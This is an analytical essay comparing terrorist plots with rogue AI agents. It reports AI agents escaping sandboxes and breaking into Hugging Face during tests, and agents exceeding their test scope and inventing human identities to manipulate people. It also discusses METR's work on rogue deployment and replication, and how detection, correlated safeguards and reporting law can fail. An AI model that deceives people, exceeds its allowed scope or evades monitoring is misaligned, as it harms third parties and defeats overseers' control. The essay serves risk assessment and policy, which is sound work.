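That gives an 86 percent chance of staying hidden for three weeks but only 7 percent for a year. An agent with a long-term aim would probably get caught, while one that could do damage in a few days might finish before anyone discovered it. Human attackers can also benefit from speed, because others have less time to notice if the attack comes within weeks of the decision. The example assumes that a company's vigilance stays constant, but the chance of discovery would presumably rise as a deployment grew and used more computing power.

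The assessment was unusually independent because the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR lists several weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another one took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymize details about themselves. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful for judging whether one was much more careless than the rest.

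The findings are also out of date, which is a larger problem. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of early December, it doesn't seem to have published a second report. Its website lists narrower work, such as an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November covers publicly available models and wasn't designed to assess the safeguards inside companies. No comparable study has tested whether METR's prediction came true.

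### METR's October 2026 review

The closest thing to an update is Anthropic's August risk report, which covers only Anthropic. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harmful things undetected. It also considered it very unlikely that they had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. Anthropic thought its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned only in particular contexts, but at most "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment was pervasive and unknown.

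In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), shared Anthropic's view of the overall risk. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

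The reason for a low risk affects how long it is likely to last. One can write the probability of a catastrophe as

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model is capable enough, a 10 percent chance that it would try, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.06 percent. If a later model has an 80 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.4 percent, or 40 times as much. A more capable model might also be harder for the safeguards to stop, which would make the increase larger, while better alignment training would make it smaller.

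The October review was much more limited than the four-company assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its feedback. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines a different part of the report more closely. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

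Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving much faster. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so other scientists can judge it.

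That criticism applies to METR's reassuring conclusions as well as its worrying ones. The October review was a best guess based on a written report, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. But both METR assessments found that limited capability was an important obstacle, which is consistent with the evidence that agents make poor judgments in long projects.

### Computers, money, identity and physical help

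Unlike a human plotter, an advanced AI model needs specialized chips and a steady supply of electricity, and whoever controls the machines can switch them off. An agent inside an AI company already has computers, but the company can watch and stop it. Outside the company, it would be beyond the developer's direct control but would need another source of computing power, whose owner might notice it. Terrorist groups face a similar trade-off between secrecy and capability.

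Money is a minor problem for most lone actors, who plan cheap attacks and already have somewhere to live, but an agent costs money for as long as it runs. In the business experiments, researchers supplied the starting funds and the agents mostly failed to earn a profit. An agent that can't cover its costs depends on someone else to pay them.

This dependence could also make financial records more useful against agents than they have been against terrorists. Banks supplied the first tip in almost none of the foiled mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots, probably in part because such plots tend to be cheap. A large rogue deployment would need far more computing power than one person's hobby project. It would have to use a company's own resources, which the company already measures, or get resources from someone outside.

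Adults also usually take for granted the legal identity that lets them open a bank account, sign a lease or take a job. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a person or company has to hold accounts and make contracts for it. The agent Mona could run a café in Stockholm because Andon Labs had provided the money and took responsibility for the business. Human plotters can struggle with these formalities too, as al-Qaeda's first would-be pilots did when they tried to rent an apartment in California, but they already have a name, a face and some kind of documents.

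Agents have already pretended to be people online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 test runs, with the usual cyber safeguards disabled, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Moody notes that agents in this incident invented human identities and used them for social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or information).

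The incident shows that an agent may try to deceive strangers without being asked to. However, using a false name in an online conversation doesn't give the agent the legal standing to enter a contract, and the name may not satisfy a bank or employer that has to verify identity. The tests also don't show how often such deception would succeed in ordinary conditions, since the people the agent contacted weren't a representative sample.

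Human plotters can do physical work themselves, but an AI agent needs a person or a robot to do it. If it hires people, it takes on some of the risk of discovery that it avoided by having no friends or neighbors. A worker who found an assignment strange could report it. The store clerk who exposed the Fort Dix plot had no connection to the plotters beyond copying their videotape. The chance of such a report grows with the amount of physical work a plan requires, but nobody can depend on one, because helpers don't always know what their work is for, and many people who do have suspicions keep quiet.

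An agent working for a malicious person would have fewer of these problems, since the person could supply money, a legal identity and physical labor. But the agent would then depend on that person's resources and discretion, which are often poor. A misaligned agent with no human accomplice would lack this help, so it might be less able to act outside a computer. It might also be harder to notice, since it would have no accomplice whose acquaintances could become suspicious.

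### METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication

METR considered these dependencies before agents were good enough to make them urgent. In 2023 it introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adapt to new circumstances. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a longer analysis it published in November 2024, described how agents that nobody controlled could multiply and cause harm.

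According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR's analysis concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such agents once they were established. METR still chose not to prioritize a dedicated danger threshold for this scenario. It preferred to measure general autonomy and adaptability, which an agent would also need for many other harmful projects.

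The 2024 analysis was about agents that had already spread outside any company's control. The 2026 finding that agents couldn't withstand a serious effort to shut them down was about agents on the computers of companies that could investigate them directly. Both conclusions could be true, because an agent that is easy to stop on those computers might be hard to stop once it has spread beyond them. However, the 2024 analysis was a scenario written when models were far weaker, and it isn't evidence that any agent could get that far.

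For a while, AI models were far from capable of rogue replication. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about two hours and 40 minutes long. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the blogger miclchen describes this as well below the level required. miclchen calls the reasoning that a model is safe in some respect if it can't do the dangerous thing, whatever its goals, an "inability argument". Such arguments become harder to make as models improve, and testers may underestimate a model if they fail to bring out its full ability.

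By June 2026 the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was more than four times as long. We can't convert that directly into a risk of rogue replication, because the tasks mostly involve software and don't test whether an agent could obtain a legal identity or persuade strangers to work for it.

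## What happens to the risk, and to defences, when some obstacles fall and others remain?

An AI agent can have far more technical skill than a human plotter and still need a person to sign a lease, so AI may remove some obstacles but leave others. How much that changes the risk depends largely on how hard the remaining obstacles are to overcome.

### A plot with four obstacles

Suppose a plotter has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan. Given a plan, the chance of having or learning the necessary skills is 40 percent. A plotter who gets that far has a 30 percent chance of staying undetected, and then a 60 percent chance of carrying out the attack. All four numbers are invented. The chance of getting past every obstacle is

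0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6 percent

Now suppose AI removes the skill obstacle and then the planning obstacle, after which detection improves.

| Situation | Planning | Skill | Staying undetected | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| No skill obstacle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9% |
| No planning obstacle either | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% |
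| Better detection | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3% |

Removing the two obstacles makes the plotter five times as likely to succeed. Better detection then cuts that chance to a sixth, slightly below where it started. Even with flawless execution, the plotter would have only a 5 percent chance of success, because success requires staying undetected.

Detection also becomes more valuable as the other obstacles fall. At the start, the same improvement would have cut the success rate from 3.6 to 0.6 percent, preventing three successes per 100 attempts. Once planning and skill no longer stop anyone, it prevents 15 per 100.

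The example assumes that the people AI helps past the first two obstacles are as good at staying undetected as those who would have got past them alone. They may well be worse, since someone who can't make a plan may also be careless. In the example, 20 percent of plotters get past planning and skill without help. If the other 80 percent have only a 15 percent chance of staying undetected, removing both obstacles raises overall success to about 11 percent rather than 18 percent.

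AI help also matters less when poor planning and lack of skill stop few plotters. If 90 percent of plotters already get past each of those obstacles, removing both raises the success rate by less than a quarter. Jensen and colleagues note that recent mass-casualty attacks in the United States are rarely complex. Bombings and assassination attempts, which they class as difficult, had 82 percent lower odds of ending in the use of a weapon than other violent plots. AI could make a bigger difference to difficult plots, but only if they fail for lack of planning or skill rather than materials.

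A lower success rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because the number of attempts can rise. A hundred attempts at a 3.6 percent success rate produce as many successes on average as 120 attempts at 3 percent. If easier planning drew in more than 20 percent more plotters, successes would rise despite the better detection. Attempts can grow much faster than that when a method spreads. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They attribute the spread so far to human skill rather than AI. Cartels are organized and well funded, so lone extremists might not take up a new method as quickly.

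### Repeated attempts by copies of one model

A 3 percent chance of success sounds reassuring until many people try. If fifty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78 percent

Fifty unrelated human plotters might succeed or fail almost independently of one another, but fifty copies of one AI model probably wouldn't, because a weakness that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too.

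*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar such errors are in forecasting. Agents that used the same model answered 50 questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that *N* agents with correlation *ρ* are worth:

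N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models helped only somewhat, lowering the correlation to 0.40 and making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how this overlap relates to a shared developer, basic design and size. These studies cover ordinary questions rather than long harmful projects, so they make correlated failure in such projects plausible but don't show how strong it would be.

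When copies tend to fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that a model has a flaw that makes every copy fail, and that without the flaw each copy has an independent 30 percent chance of success. Any single attempt still has a 3 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is only about 10 percent.

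Both examples average 1.5 successes. Independent attempts typically produce one or two, whereas attempts that share a flaw usually all fail, but if any succeed, about 15 do. A long run of failures by one model is therefore weak evidence of how the next model will do, since it may not have the flaw.

Safeguards can share flaws as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that layers of security protect a system because they are unlikely to fail in the same place at the same time. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of problems together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same problems. The paper cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have given.

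An early failure can also alert defenders. Suppose the fifty attempts happen one after another, each with a 3 percent chance of success, and after each failure someone has a 20 percent chance of discovering the whole series and ending it. The risk of discovery lowers the chance of at least one success from 78 percent to about 13 percent.

This works best when one organization controls every copy and can switch them all off. Arresting one lone actor doesn't stop the others, though it may make police more watchful. Jensen and colleagues tested whether plots fared worse in a city or county that had suffered an attack in the previous two years. The odds that attackers used a weapon were 28 percent lower there, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the standard error shows that the data are consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction in those odds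 to an increase of about half.

A company with full control can also fail to stop an agent in time. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then said that its agents had done it during an internal test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the break-in. The 20 percent in the example therefore has to cover both noticing a failure and acting on it.

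### How far does the comparison with terrorists hold?

Much of the case for comparing terrorists with AI agents is that both need a long series of steps to go right. Small chances of failure add up over many steps, whether a person or a machine takes them, so the comparison doesn't require agents to resemble people psychologically.

Human success rates at each step can't be treated as constants and applied to AI agents. They come only from humans, facing police forces that have had decades to learn how people behave. Even among humans, the share of plots in PIRUS-Plots that achieved their aim fell by almost half between the 1990s and the following decade, mostly because plotters took up harder tasks.

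AI agents also change too fast for this kind of record-keeping. PIRUS-Plots contains 244 attempted mass-casualty attacks over 32 years. By the time anyone had collected as many cases for AI agents, the early ones would describe systems nobody used anymore. Defences are changing as well, so a rate that was accurate when calculated might soon be too high or too low.

The most serious problem is that there are no known cases of AI agents with lasting malicious goals from which to calculate how often they fail. In the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, agents were trying to complete tests that their developers had given them. Those incidents provide evidence about particular obstacles, such as whether a company notices what its agents are doing, but not about an agent that wants to do harm and keeps trying. A few cases wouldn't establish the failure rate either. If ten such agents tried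 and all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Researchers would also know only about the attempts that someone had discovered, as they do with human plots.

Kempkey and colleagues chose not to put numbers on the risk of losing control of advanced AI because the mechanisms they studied were so speculative that numbers would have been "false precision." They also warn that assessing routes to harm separately can understate the total risk if the routes reinforce one another, or count the same cause twice if they all depend on the spread of AI. The four-obstacle example has a similar weakness, since a single advance in AI could affect several obstacles at once.

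For these reasons, terrorism research is more useful for identifying the obstacles than for predicting how often an agent would get past them. It isn't clear whether agents would fail more or less often than human plotters. Agents have more technical skill than most plotters, but unlike human plotters, they work on computers that belong to someone else and record everything they do.

### Which defenses depend on human weaknesses?

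Many defenses against terrorism rely on human weaknesses. Bystanders can report a plot because plotters talk, informants can get close because plotters want help or company, and the threat of prison deters people who fear it. An AI agent may have none of these weaknesses. Weapon controls instead rely on a plotter's need for a physical object, which an agent with a physical plan would share.

The older defenses still apply to a person who directs an agent. They leave the largest gap when an agent pursues a harmful goal of its own. Other people would then have to notice the warning signs that friends and neighbors notice in a human plotter.

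Fear of punishment still applies to the companies that build agents, which have money and reputations to lose. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A lawsuit can't frighten an agent, but it might make a developer more careful. It is too early to know whether this one has.

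### Reports by staff

The closest counterpart to a bystander's tip is a report by an employee who sees an agent do something alarming. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, it protects employees of the largest AI developers who report certain risks or violations. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a state website where the public can also send confidential reports.

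California's AI law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same problem might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

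Terrorism research suggests that it would be a mistake to cut back on ways for ordinary people to report suspicions. The wider community supplied far more first leads on mass-casualty plots than family and friends did, and the store clerk who exposed the Fort Dix plot had no responsibility for security. If AI incidents are similar, many useful reports would come from people whose jobs have nothing to do with safety.

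An AI company employee deciding whether to report an incident may be in a different position from a store clerk deciding whether to call the police. The clerk has little to lose, while the employee may risk a career and valuable shares. But employees aren't accomplices, so they have less to hide than plotters, who rarely inform on their own groups. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The letter shows that many are willing to criticize the industry in public, but not that they would report a particular incident at their own company. So far, there is no well-documented case of a report under California's SB 53 stopping an agent from doing harm.

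### Reports by companies

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois have passed laws that define AI security incidents in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and only if the incident shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

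The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the law. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Observers disagree about why. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of a material increase in catastrophic risk would have been the hardest to meet.

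Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of all these events because the companies chose to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

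Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the definition. A company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until someone investigates, but the report is meant to start that investigation. They would require companies to report unexpected or dangerous abilities and security failures, even if nobody was hurt, and would include models used only internally. To limit the burden, most of these reports could be periodic rather than urgent. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators investigate and share what they learn, which some state laws restrict.

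Reports are unlikely to stop an attack in progress. The average jihadist plot in the United States lasts about nine months, which gives the police time to act on a tip, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions in a matter of hours. Hugging Face noticed and stopped them itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test, so a legal reporting deadline of 15 days or even 24 hours would have made no difference.

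A report could still help prevent the next incident, but only if it reaches someone with the authority and knowledge to act. In the series of fifty attempts, if a failure had a 50 percent chance of ending the series instead of 20 percent, the chance of at least one success would fall from 13 to about 6 percent.

### Outside assessment

Outside investigators can look for problems that employees miss or that a company would rather not publicize. SB 53 doesn't require companies to give them access. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in at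 Hugging Face. Nobody can test that claim, and audits might not have prevented the incident.

Without voluntary assessment, we would know much less about what agents inside the leading companies can do, or about OpenAI's incident. But the companies have a lot of influence over what the investigators examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry by METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, which are among the first questions a regulator would ask after an accident in another industry.

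METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, which affected how it designed its assessment of four of them and which redactions it contested. Assessors with a legal right to enter wouldn't need to be so accommodating.

Two newer California laws create part of the necessary system but don't make audits compulsory. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 sets up a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029. If agents keep improving at anything like their recent pace, the ones those auditors examine will be very different from today's.

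California may go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These proposals are not law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later rules, but agrees that the state needs stronger outside assessment and more information about serious incidents.

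Mandatory audits would have weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which AI models judging other models favored ones similar to themselves. If an auditor and a developer relied on similar AI systems to review the same evidence, the auditor might miss what the developer missed. There is also no evidence yet that audits reduce the number of incidents, because no government has required them for long enough to find out.

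### Checks on weapons, supplies and services

Access to a weapon is one of the strongest predictors of success in PIRUS-Plots. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters who had acquired a weapon for the plot had about ten times the odds of using one and about 3.5 times the odds of achieving their aim. If plotters who hadn't acquired a weapon had a 5 percent chance of using one, odds ten times as high would mean a chance of about 34 percent, not 50.

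Some of this association is inevitable, since nobody can use a weapon they don't have. Some plotters lacked a weapon because the police had arrested them before they could get one. The finding therefore doesn't show how many attacks stricter controls would prevent. Weapons had been acquired in 86 percent of the pairs of person and plot analyzed, sometimes from undercover officers, so controls didn't stop most people in the dataset.

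American law requires licensed gun dealers to check a buyer's background, but the checks can only catch people with something on record. In 62 percent of the pairs, the plotter had no known criminal history. An AI agent has no criminal record either, and no legal identity to check, so it would need a person or company to buy things on its behalf. The seller could check that buyer, but an innocent buyer who didn't know what the order was for would pass.

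Checks on the order itself avoid this problem because they don't depend on who is buying. The European Union restricts the sale of certain chemicals to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. In the United States, a 2024 policy required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy.

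The plot data provide little evidence of how well such checks work. PIRUS-Plots doesn't separate suppliers' tips from other community tips, and it can't include people who gave up because a seller refused them. Banks also have to verify their customers' identities, but they rarely supplied the first lead, perhaps because most plots are cheap. A check on supplies could be more useful against a plan that needs something rare, since ordinary customers would place few similar orders. It would do nothing against an agent that could cause harm entirely through computers.
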